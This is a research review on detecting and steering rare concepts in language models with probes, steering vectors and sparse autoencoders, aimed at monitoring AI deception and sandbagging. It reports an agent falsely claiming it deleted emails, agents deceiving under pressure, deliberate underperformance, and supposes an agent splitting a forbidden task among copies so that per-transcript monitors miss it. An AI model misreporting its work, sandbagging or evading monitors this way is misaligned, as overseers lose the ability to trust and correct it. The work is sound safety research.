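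In most cases, these probes transferred better between five deception datasets. They sometimes did worse on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, where dataset-specific details are useful. The study also reports improvements for sycophancy and for transfer between sycophancy and deception, with similar results in an 8-billion-parameter model.

A probe restricted to three coordinates has little room to fit accidental features, but it also misses anything that the characters don't have in common. Whistleblowers and spin doctors are familiar figures in pretraining text. The probe could detect a rare strategy if the model represents it as a variation on what a spin doctor does, but it would mostly miss a strategy that has its own direction.

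Probes detected sandbagging poorly in both studies that tested it in small models, with an AUROC of 0.518 for the original probe in Gemma-2-9B and 0.606 in Llama-3.1-8B. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored above 0.96 on sandbagging in a 70-billion-parameter model. Model size seems at least as likely as the concept's rarity to explain the low scores, though people probably do write less about deliberate underperformance than about plain lying. The tests were not identical, because the models wrote their own responses.

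### A good ranking and thousands of false alarms

Even a probe that ranks cases well can fail as an alarm when the behaviour is rare in practice. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for AI agents that mislead their users. Its benchmark gives agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and pressures them with obstacles such as query limits or conflicting orders. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query limit and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted everything it was supposed to. A language model labelled each run by comparing the agent's reports with a log of its actions.

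The researchers trained a linear probe to detect false reports like this one. It achieved an AUROC of 0.979 on runs by Gemini models, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). It caught 21 at a 2% rate and all 37 at 5%. Most deceptive runs therefore scored higher than nearly all harmless runs, but lower than the highest-scoring 1% of them.

Suppose a developer monitors 1 million cases, of which one in 10,000 is deceptive. That makes 100 deceptive cases and 999,900 harmless ones. If the measured rates applied to them, the probe would perform as follows:

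| False positive rate | Deceptive cases caught, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms to check per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 9,999 | 530 |
| 2% | 57 | 19,998 | 350 |
| 5% | 100 | 49,995 | 500 |

In general, the share of alarms that are true is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate. At the 1% threshold this is 0.19%. If one case in 100 were deceptive instead, the same probe at the same threshold would be right in 16% of its alarms.

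The illustration probably overstates the probe's performance. Zhang and colleagues set the false positive rate per turn (one step of the agent's work) but measured recall per run, and a run averages 16 turns. If each harmless turn independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 15% of harmless runs would have at least one. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, so the true figure may be lower. Zhang and colleagues also ran the probe on the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the agents' transcripts. A probe on the agent's own activations might do better or worse.

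For half of its alarms to be true at a recall of 18.9%, the probe could flag only about one harmless case in 53,000. Confirming a rate that low would take about 160,000 harmless cases with no false alarms, because zero false alarms in n cases shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. The probe's test set contained only 295 runs without false reports. Logs of ordinary use could supply the rest, since only about 16 of every 160,000 cases would be deceptive at this base rate. These logs might also contain features that overlap with the target's direction but are missing from small test sets.

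Rare behaviour also makes recall hard to measure. The nine models in the benchmark deceived at very different rates, even under pressure designed to provoke deception. The judge found deception in 114 of 459 runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, seven of 405 by GPT-6 Astra and none of 472 by Claude Opus 5. A developer whose model had the same result as Claude Opus 5 would have no real cases from the benchmark to train or test a probe on.

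The same problem affected the less common types of deception. The judge found so few cases of concealment and evasive wording that Zhang and colleagues generated artificial ones to train probes for them. The combined test for all types contained only two more deceptive runs than the test for false reports alone, so its recall of 17.9% at a 1% false positive rate barely measures performance on those types. Even a monitor that catches 95 of 100 deceptive cases may miss every case of an unusual strategy that accounts for only two or three of the 100.

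### How production systems limit false alarms

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both built probes to detect attacks that are very rare among ordinary requests. They handle false alarms mainly by using the probe as a first filter that takes little compute and sending doubtful cases to a larger model.

For their cyberattack probes, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of two error rates. Because attacks are so rare, they gave the share of ordinary traffic wrongly flagged ten times the weight of the share of attacks missed. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, one missed attack still counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

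The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and missed 8.6% of short attacks. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, it would catch 91 of the 100 attacks in a million requests and raise about 7,000 false alarms. It did worse on less typical inputs. It flagged 6.7% of legitimate questions about cybersecurity and missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

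Some other probes failed almost completely when the kind of input changed. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. Another that used the highest-scoring tokens caught all of these attacks but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The developers had defined and labelled the category of attack, so the failures came from changes in format and length, not from the concept's rarity in pretraining.

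The researchers then combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Requests with a very low probe score pass, those with a very high score count as attacks, and Gemini classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide.

Anthropic's system uses a similar design to guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a linear probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout every conversation. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

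The company ran this system on real traffic for a month from December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Per million exchanges, the classifier would check about 55,000 and the system would flag 500. If one exchange in 10,000 were a real attempt, there would be 100 real attempts per million, so at least 400 of the 500 flags would still be false. But a developer could review 500 cases far more easily than 10,000.

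The flag rate doesn't measure how many real attempts the system missed. Anthropic estimated the system's robustness by having people attack it. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious vulnerability, and no single method extracted detailed answers to all eight target questions.

This is encouraging for niche hazardous knowledge, because a linear probe is useful on such topics in a realistic setting. But the probe only has to recognise that an exchange may belong to a broad, well-defined category, and broad probes also worked for medicine in the token-filtered models. The results don't show that the probe could identify one obscure technique among harmless questions about the same field.

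Adding a second monitor would also make the AgentDecept probe more useful. At its 5% threshold, the probe would pass about 50,000 of the million cases to the second monitor, including nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones. If that monitor caught 90% of the deceptive cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, about 590 alarms would remain, 90 of them true. However, the probe and the second monitor may wrongly flag the same harmless cases.

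The second monitor can confirm a probe's alarm only if it can recognise the evidence. An agent's false report contradicts its log, so a language model that reads both can confirm the alarm. But when an agent divides a forbidden task among copies of itself, each copy's transcript may look harmless, and a second monitor that reads one transcript at a time would probably dismiss a correct alarm.

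## Steering toward or away from rare concepts

A steering vector's errors directly affect the model's output, whereas a second monitor can correct some of a probe's errors. Steering also requires more of a representation than detection does, because a steering vector must change the output in the intended way and leave the model's other features roughly unchanged, while a probe can use any direction that separates two groups of examples.

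### Changing one feature and leaving the rest alone

Overlap between features affects a steering vector in every text, but affects a probe only in some. In the earlier example, a rare feature's direction r had a cosine of 0.5 with a common feature's direction c. The common feature can distort the reading of a probe along r only in texts where that feature is active. But adding 4r to the activations raises the reading along c by 2 in every text, so later layers process a question about gardening as if the common feature were strongly present. Using r − 0.5c instead removes this overlap, but a designer would have to find every overlap that matters, including overlaps with features absent from the test texts.

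Errors in the estimated direction cause a similar problem. Let π be the cosine between the steering vector and the concept's true direction. Steering with strength α moves the activation by απ along the true direction and by α√(1 − π²) in directions unrelated to the concept. To suppress a concept, auditors can remove the activation's component along a vector v of length 1:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

This leaves 1 − π² of the concept in place, which is 19% if π is 0.9 and 75% if π is 0.5.

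As with probes, a weakly represented concept makes an accurate direction harder to find. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation (100 noisy directions and a shift of δ standard deviations), a difference-of-means steering vector gives:

| Shift δ | Examples in each group | π | Concept left after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.56 | 69% |
| 3 | 500 | 0.98 | 4% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.22 | 95% |
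| 1 | 500 | 0.85 | 29% |

These figures assume that the two groups differ only in the concept. If they also differ in length or subject, more examples won't remove the resulting error. But an imperfect vector can still be useful. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), which studied concepts such as joy, depression and evil, found that steering still worked with ten positive and ten negative examples. So a shortage of labels doesn't by itself rule out steering, at least for a concept the model represents well.

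Even a perfectly accurate direction does nothing if the later layers don't turn it into words, as Billa found for odd and even numbers.

### Ordinary concepts are hard to steer too

Steering often fails for concepts that are not rare. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested 40 datasets, mostly multiple-choice questions about a model's personality and behaviour, on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question they computed

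m = logit(intended answer) − logit(other answer)

which is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. They defined steerability as the slope of m as the steering strength rises from −1.5 to 1.5. With a steerability of 1, each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of the intended answer by about 2.7.

The slope varied greatly between inputs. In several datasets it was negative for almost half the inputs, which means the vector made the intended answer less likely on those inputs. Some of this variation came from the format. A vector could work much better when the intended answer was labelled "A" than when it was labelled "B", or the reverse, even though the researchers had balanced the labels in the examples used to build it.

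Steerability depended more on the dataset than on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two models across datasets. Pretraining frequency could still have an effect, because each dataset combines a concept with a particular set of examples, and a concept that is rare on the web was probably rare in both models' training text.

Changing the prompts while keeping the concept the same helps separate the effects of the two. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of prompt for building the vectors. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, but no prompt type was clearly better. Braun's thesis adds that datasets that were easy to steer with one prompt type tended to be easy to steer with the others. The wording of the prompt therefore seems to matter less than the concept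 or the questions about it.

Tan and colleagues also tested vectors under new instructions, such as a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors usually transferred, but less well when the new instruction changed how the model behaved without steering. The correlations were weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). Tan and colleagues still consider this a problem, because developers often want to steer a model toward something it doesn't normally do. Provoking an unusual deception strategy in a safety test would be one example.

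Steering success also depends on the kind of concept. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small models toward 150 concepts and had a language model judge 1.4 million responses. A response counted as a success if it answered the prompt coherently and showed the concept. With difference-of-means vectors, the success rate was 9–12% for surface features such as emojis or capital letters, 21–30% for discourse features such as asking a clarifying question, and 20–27% for personas, topics and overall style. These rates are averages over many steering strengths, including some far too weak or too strong, so a well-chosen strength would do better.

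Emojis and capital letters are common in web text, so rarity doesn't explain why they were the hardest to steer. A fair test of the effect of rarity would compare rare and common concepts of the same kind and tune the steering strength for each concept, because the range of strengths that worked varied widely and was sometimes very narrow. If every concept were steered at the same strength, a rare one could look impossible to steer when it only needed a different strength.

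Fan and colleagues left out the concepts from AxBench, a widely used steering benchmark, because many, such as "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems", were too specific to fit a wide range of prompts. Niche hazards are specific in the same way, so the study provides little evidence about them.

### Predicting success from the examples

The activations used to build a steering vector can help predict whether it will work. In his thesis, Braun compared 36 behaviour datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated the two groups well.

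Agreement among the pairs' differences matters because the steering vector is their average. Suppose half of the pairs differ by (1, 3) and the other half by (1, −3). The average difference is (1, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.32 with either one. This could happen if a model represented a rare strategy differently in spy novels and software logs.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line approximates the behaviour's representation poorly, and that these representations are often nonlinear. But noise alone can also lower the agreement between pairs' differences. In the example with 100 noisy directions, the strong concept (δ = 3) lies along a single direction, yet a typical pair's difference has a cosine of only about 0.21 with it. We therefore can't tell from low agreement whether a concept is represented weakly or nonlinearly. Averaging the differences within each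 kind of scenario would help distinguish the two, because averaging reduces noise but preserves real differences between scenarios.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

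SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

where ‖μ‖² is the squared length of the steering vector and the denominator adds up the variances of every activation entry in the positive and negative groups. Across datasets and layers, SNR had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounted for more than half of the variation (0.76² = 0.58). The correlation remained 0.74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer.

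To find out why SNR predicts steering, they built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction:

x = αv₀ + Σᵢ βᵢvᵢ

Here v₀ is the target feature's direction, the other vᵢ are directions of unrelated features, and only a few βᵢ are nonzero at a time. SNR closely tracked π, the cosine between the steering vector and v₀ (rank correlation 0.91). SNR correlated only modestly with the number of unrelated features active at once (−0.33) and not with the largest overlap between features (−0.01).

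The last result is only limited evidence against the idea that entanglement makes rare concepts hard to steer, because the unrelated features followed the same distribution in both groups and so mostly cancelled out in the difference of means. In real examples of a rare strategy, related features usually appear alongside it and would tilt the vector toward them. The test also didn't use a language model, so it couldn't show whether overlap causes side effects. If rarity weakens a concept, its ‖μ‖² would be smaller and its SNR therefore lower, and low SNR was associated with poor steering in real models. Bhattarai and Alhanai didn't relate SNR to pretraining frequency, and they caution that something else could cause both high separation and successful steering.

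### When steering begins to work during pretraining

A model may be able to express a concept before a steering vector can control it. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) studied checkpoints of CrystalCoder, an open model with about seven billion parameters. They briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogue, built a direction for anger from pairs of short scenarios, and had ChatGPT rate how angry the steered answers were. Steering had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, and then its effect rose sharply. Prompts could make the model express anger earlier in training.

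The worry about rare concepts depends on ability developing before control, as it did here. Fear and anger became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust took longer and still responded more weakly at the end of training. If steering a concept depends on the model having seen enough examples of it, training might end before a rare concept becomes steerable.

The researchers didn't count how often the training text expressed each emotion, so frequency may have nothing to do with these differences. All six emotions they tested are common in text. They also used the same steering strength for every emotion and checkpoint, which could hide effects that appear only at other strengths. In a related test, steering toward correct answers on reasoning questions reduced accuracy early in training and improved it only at later checkpoints. She and colleagues suggest that the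 early vectors were mostly noise. A steering vector for a poorly learned concept could therefore make the model perform worse rather than have no effect.

### A test of word frequency

*What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) is one study that did compare steering with word frequency, and it found no relationship. It used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 48 layers with 128 experts each and uses eight experts per layer for each token.

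For each concept, the researchers found the expert in each layer to which the router most often sent the concept's words. They then raised the router's scores for those experts in the middle layers while the model continued neutral prompts such as "Let me tell you about". For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen experts. Steering toward religion made religious words about seven times as likely as steering with random experts did. The researchers had chosen the experts using Chinese words and measured the effect on English ones, so the model wasn't just repeating the words used to choose the experts.

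Among nine concepts, steering had a strong effect on religion and money, a weak effect on law, and no reliable effect on medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion or time. Steering toward nature made words about nature less likely and religious words more likely. The correlation between steering success and word frequency was only 0.11. The number of tokens in each word, which is another sign of rarity because tokenisers usually split rare words, didn't predict success either.

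This is the most direct evidence against a link between rarity and steering, but it is weak. With nine concepts, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The nine concepts are also all common. The researchers were testing whether rarer words are easier to steer, whereas the worry is that they are harder. Their measure may favour rare words, because the probability of an already common word has less room to multiply. They suggest this as a reason a second list of money words showed no effect.

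Routing also works differently from a steering vector. Adding a vector changes the activation itself, so the change reaches every later layer and may lead the router to choose different experts. Raising a router score changes only which experts process the activation entering that layer and how heavily the model weights them. A concept could have a clear direction in the activations but no experts of its own, in which case a vector might work and routing might not. The routing intervention was also unusually strong, raising the chosen expert's weight from about 0.42, typical of the router's first choice, to 0.96.

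Steering by routing had little effect on the subject of the model's text but a large effect on its format. Words about money became 3.6 times as probable as with random experts, but they still made up only about 1% of the generated text. When the researchers routed colons in Python code to the experts for colons in clock times, digits rose from 9% to 79% of the output. Steering only the first four tokens raised them to 60%, probably because each digit makes another digit more likely. Athmaram and colleagues suspect that concept words don't reinforce themselves in this way. In Fan and colleagues' study, steering vectors worked worst on surface features. The two studies tested different features and models, but the contrast is another reason not to assume that a result about routing applies to vectors.

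### Pretraining a model to be steered

If ordinary pretraining doesn't produce a usable direction, a developer could add a control during pretraining. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, with a separate input, derived from sparse autoencoder features, that describes the next stretch of text. The model learned to use these descriptions because they helped it predict the text. The researchers made the descriptions more useful by joining pieces of unrelated documents, which made the preceding text a poorer guide to what came next. Changing the description steers the finished model. A second method needs a one-sentence account of the concept instead of labelled examples.

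Mancelle-3B scored 1.31 on 100 AxBench concepts held out from its training, with a language model rating each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept. Difference-of-means vectors on Pythia-2.8B, a model of similar size, reached 1.11, but only at a strength that made the text almost unreadable (a fluency score of 0.03 out of 2, compared with 0.97 for Mancelle-3B). Pythia scored higher, at 1.61, after fine-tuning on similar steered conversations with an instruction in the prompt.

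The larger advantage was in resisting attempts to undo the steering. When an attacker optimised a few artificial input tokens to undo it, Mancelle-3B kept 81% of its concept score, while the fine-tuned versions of Pythia kept 33–42%. Attacks that directly changed the model's activations weakened Mancelle-3B's steering about as much as they weakened ordinary steering.

None of this tested rare concepts. The researchers didn't use the held-out concepts to build the steering method, but the corpus could still contain plenty of text about them. One of the test concepts concerned electrical circuits and networks. Castillo and colleagues also discarded features active in fewer than 0.001% of text segments, or about 4,200 of the roughly 420 million in the training data. They then merged similar features and kept the 844 groups that best covered the corpus, so a rare subject had little chance of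 getting its own group.

A combination of common groups might still describe a rare concept. "Forbidden", "delegation" and "concealment" might together come close to describing an AI agent that splits a forbidden task among its copies, but a niche laboratory technique would be harder to describe this way. A developer could reserve a group for a known hazard, but would have to choose it before pretraining and find or write enough text about it. The toxicity experiment on OLMo-1B changed the amount of training text about a concept, but toxicity was already common.

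### Checking a vector for a rare concept

A designer can estimate the accuracy of a steering vector without knowing the true direction by dividing the examples into two halves, building a vector from each, and computing the cosine between them. If the only errors are independent noise, this cosine is about π², where π is each half's cosine with the true direction. A value of 0.25 implies a π of about 0.5. The halves should come from different kinds of scenario, because a feature shared by all the examples, such as their format, would raise the cosine without making either vector more accurate.

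SNR is also easy to compute, but it is misleading when examples are scarce. Random variation gives even a meaningless vector some length, so with n independent examples in each group, the measured SNR is too high by about 1/n. With ten examples per group, a concept that the model doesn't represent at all would have a measured SNR of about 0.1, more than twice the true SNR of the strong concept in the earlier table (0.045). Recomputing SNR after shuffling the labels shows how much of it is due to chance.

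As with probes, a comparison vector for plain lying, built from the same number and format of examples, helps distinguish the effects of rarity from those of poor data. Researchers can first screen single-word concepts in a smaller model. Billa's logit-lens measure in a 1.5-billion-parameter model predicted steering effects in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.88.

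The final test should measure the model's behaviour at a range of steering strengths and report the share of inputs that the vector pushes the wrong way, because an average can hide them. It should use free-form answers as well as answer probabilities, since in the routing study the probabilities changed but the text did not. It should also include the comparison with random vectors described earlier and a check that the vector doesn't harm performance on unrelated tasks. Fan and colleagues' predictor can reduce the work of finding a good strength. It compares activations with and without steering over the first six tokens of an answer to predict whether the steering will be too weak, successful or too strong. For difference-of-means vectors, its average F1 score over the three outcomes was about 0.72 on concepts it had not been trained on.

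Suppression is harder to check, because when a model rarely shows a behaviour, there are few cases where auditors could see it disappear. If they suppress a rare concept and the model behaves as before, the concept may have played no part, or the vector may have failed to remove most of it. Auditors can rule out a failed vector only by testing it where the concept is known to affect the output, for example in a copy of the model trained to show the behaviour. Even then, the training may have made the concept's representation stronger than it is in the original model.

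## Finding rare concepts without labels

An auditor can't build a probe or a steering vector for a deception strategy nobody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem to avoid this problem because they learn features from ordinary text without labels. An auditor can run the model on transcripts, see which features are active and investigate any that seem unexpected.

In the best-known demonstration, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current model. They found features for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, bioweapons and backdoors in code, and changing the strength of such features changed what the model wrote. They cautioned that a model can know about lies without lying. However, people write a lot about most of these subjects, and SAE training favours common concepts over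 rare ones.

### Why the training loss favours common concepts

Training an SAE minimises the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

Here x̂ is the reconstructed activation, fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i is active, and dᵢ is that feature's direction. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active features. The second term includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making fᵢ tiny and dᵢ very long.

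Suppose a concept has its own direction at right angles to all others, and appears with strength v in a share p of tokens.

1. If no feature represents the concept, the error is v² whenever it appears, which adds pv² to the average loss.
2. If a feature of length 1 represents it with strength f, the loss is (v − f)² + λf whenever it appears. This is smallest at f = v − λ/2, where it equals λv − λ²/4.
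3. The feature therefore lowers the average loss by p(v² − λv + λ²/4) = p(v − λ/2)².

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) uses a simpler version, p(1 − λ), which assumes that every concept has a strength of 1 and that its feature reconstructs it perfectly. An SAE with N features then minimizes its loss by representing the N most frequent concepts. With λ = 0.1, a feature for a concept that appears once per 100 tokens lowers the loss by 0.009. For a concept that appears once per billion tokens, the reduction is ten million times smaller.

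This resembles the increase in loss from dropping a feature in the toy models of superposition, but here the limited capacity is the SAE's, and the model itself may represent the concept well. If rarity also weakens the model's representation, the gain from learning the concept is even smaller. Halving v from 1 to 0.5 reduces the gain by another factor of 4.5. If v is below λ/2, the gain is zero, and no SAE trained with that λ would learn the concept, however large its dictionary.

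Common concepts can also take up more than one feature each. One San Francisco feature in Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE became two in the middle-sized one and 11 in the largest. Michaud and colleagues examined a more extreme possibility, in which a concept is represented as a curve, such as the circle formed by the days of the week. An SAE can cover a circle with dozens of features, each responding to a short arc, and each additional feature lowers the loss slightly. In a simulation where the most common concept absorbed features this way and all the others were simple directions, an SAE with 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts. They don't know whether this happens in real models. When the points in their toy data also varied in distance from the centre, extra features soon stopped helping.

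### A billion features for one mention per billion tokens

Templeton and colleagues measured how rare a concept could be and still have its own feature. Their three SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. For each concept, they gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features at the last token. Claude described what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether any description specifically named the concept. The researchers tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

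Common names almost always had a feature, while rare ones usually didn't. A name had a 50% chance of having a feature at a frequency slightly below 1/n, where n is the number of live features (those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens). The largest SAE had only about 12 million live features, so its 50% threshold was roughly one mention per 12 million tokens. The pattern was similar across all four categories.

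By the same rule, an SAE would need about a billion live features to represent a concept that appears once per billion tokens. The computing power needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the amount of training text. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept, the text must grow in proportion to the number of features. Going from 12 million to a billion live features would then take about 7,000 times as much computing power.

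The definition of a live feature tends to exclude features for rare concepts. A concept that appears once per 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 10 million tokens, so a feature that responded only to that concept would usually count as dead.

A concept may need to appear far less often for a model to represent it linearly than for an SAE to learn a feature for it. Merullo and colleagues' threshold for a nearly linear relation in OLMo-7B was about one co-occurrence per billion tokens, roughly 80 times lower than the threshold for Anthropic's largest SAE. The comparison is loose because the first threshold is for pairs of terms and the second is for single names in a different model, but it suggests that an SAE could miss many concepts that a linear probe would detect.

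### A blind SAE or a weak representation

Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a feature was missing because the concept was rare in the model's pretraining data or because it was rare in the SAEs' training data. The two datasets were very similar, so a concept rare in one was also rare in the other.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest SAE. The SAE probably missed representations that the model has, but correct answers don't prove that the model represents each borough linearly in its middle layer.

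Several common features can also together describe a rare concept. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" are enough to identify New York City. In Anthropic's SAEs, an average of up to 300 features were active on each token, and 300 features can form about 4.5 million combinations of three, so an auditor who hasn't thought of a concept is unlikely to notice the combination that describes it.

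Comparing an SAE with a supervised linear probe on the same activations is a more direct way to find out whether information about a concept is missing from the activations or just not isolated by the SAE. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues did this for image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), using photographs of birds with 312 labelled attributes, such as a striped belly. For each attribute, they chose the set of up to three SAE features that best predicted it. Every type of SAE did much worse than the linear probes, so the activations contained information that the SAEs hadn't isolated in a few features. These SAEs were small, with at most 4,096 features.

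Larger dictionaries didn't reliably solve the problem. In one common type of SAE, the matches for bird attributes improved with size up to 2,048 features. But when the researchers edited photographs to change only one attribute, the matched features in the larger SAEs often didn't respond as expected. Some of the apparent improvement with size is due to chance, since even untrained SAEs matched the attributes better as they grew. Chance matches are probably a bigger problem for rare concepts, because there are fewer examples to rule them out.

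An auditor might instead look for text whose activations the SAE reconstructs poorly, since the SAE may lack a feature for something in that text. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that this would isolate rare concepts. A linear map from the original activation predicted about half of the SAE's error, so a large part of the error is systematic. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. And a large error doesn't show which concept is missing, so text about an unusual hazard could look the same as text about an obscure sports statistic.

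### Training an SAE on one subject

If a concept is missing only because the SAE saw too little of it, training the SAE on different text should help, even without changing the model. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) developed specialised SAEs on this principle in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They start with a small set of texts on a subject, retrieve related passages from a large corpus, and continue training a general SAE on those passages.

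The physics experiment used a seed of 9,200 tokens from research papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens from a web corpus. Searching by overall meaning worked better than searching by keywords, especially when the SAE was tested on physics text in a different format. Training repeatedly on the seed itself helped only with text similar to the seed.

The loss formula explains why this should work. Suppose a concept appears 100 times in a billion tokens. If the search gathers all 100 passages into a set of 10 million tokens, the concept's frequency rises from one per 10 million tokens to one per 100,000, so a feature for it lowers the loss 100 times as much as it would in the original billion tokens.

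To measure coverage, the researchers listed the ten tokens that each feature promoted most and checked which tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised SAE covered many more rare tokens than an SAE trained further on the whole web corpus, and many of the additional tokens were physics terms. Results for toxic text were similar. This test suits technical vocabulary better than deception strategies, which often have no specific word.

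Within physics text, ordinary training still favours the common concepts. The researchers therefore also tried tilted empirical risk minimisation, which replaces the average loss over N examples with

L̃(t) = (1/t) ln[(1/N) Σᵢ e^(tLᵢ)]

where Lᵢ is the SAE's loss on example i. As t approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as t grows, it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one rare example has a loss of 5:

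| t | Tilted loss | Weight of the rare example in a training update |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.04 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.43 | 36% |
| 5 | 4.08 | Almost 100% |

A tilted loss emphasises whatever the SAE reconstructs worst, which may be garbled text instead of a hazard. In a test on a tiny model trained on children's stories, a very large tilt reduced errors on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. On physics text, more tilt shifted the specialised SAE's coverage further toward rare tokens and made its features broader. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between control and recall, because broad features are better for detecting that something rare is present and narrow ones are better for editing a particular concept.

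Specialised SAEs without the tilt produced the paper's headline result, a gain of 12.5 percentage points in accuracy at telling professors from nurses in short biographies. The classifier's training examples included only male professors and female nurses, so it relied on gender and was only 24.4% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession. The researchers then removed SAE features that carried information about gender. They repeated the test with dictionaries cut to an eighth of their size, to imitate a general SAE that lacks many relevant features. The table shows accuracy for the worst group, before and after retraining the classifier without the removed features.

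| SAE | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to an eighth | 78.8% | 88.5% |

With full dictionaries, retraining reduced the gain from 12.5 points to 0.5. With the smaller ones, the gain remained above 30 points, which suggests that specialisation helps most when the general SAE lacks the necessary features. A general SAE would lack them for a rare concept, but the experiment tested common subjects (gender, nursing and teaching). The researchers also used labelled examples from all four groups to choose which features to remove, and an auditor looking for an unknown concept would have no labels.

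Specialised SAEs can't find a concept in a subject that nobody thought to examine. Five biographies were enough to seed the gender experiment, but someone had to choose biographies. The method could still reveal unknown concepts within a known subject. For example, an SAE specialised in transcripts of supervised AI agents might develop a feature for a strategy that no one had described. Searching the pretraining text would find little if the developer had filtered out the topic or if no text described the strategy. Auditors would then need another source, such as the agents' own logs.

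### Features that change from run to run

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random weights. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found that rare features varied the most between runs. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the small model Pythia-160M, paired features across runs as closely as possible, and measured the cosine similarity of each pair.

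| Times active per million tokens | Features | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Two features with a similarity of around 0.5 usually respond to different things. When a language model compared descriptions of paired features, pairs with similarities between 0.34 and 0.58 scored 4.1 out of 10 for similar meaning, while more similar pairs averaged 8.3. Even the rarest features in the table were active at least once per 10 million tokens, which is at least 100 times as often as a concept that appears once per billion.

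Experiments on artificial data with known directions suggest that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) miss rare concepts because they assign them disproportionately few features. In one experiment, an SAE with 80 features had to represent 800 directions, in ten equal groups that differed in frequency. The number of features a group received grew with roughly the 1.4th power of its frequency, so a group ten times as common received about 25 times as many. The rare groups had far too few features for all their directions. In a larger experiment, the rarest directions that the SAE learned were the least consistent between runs.

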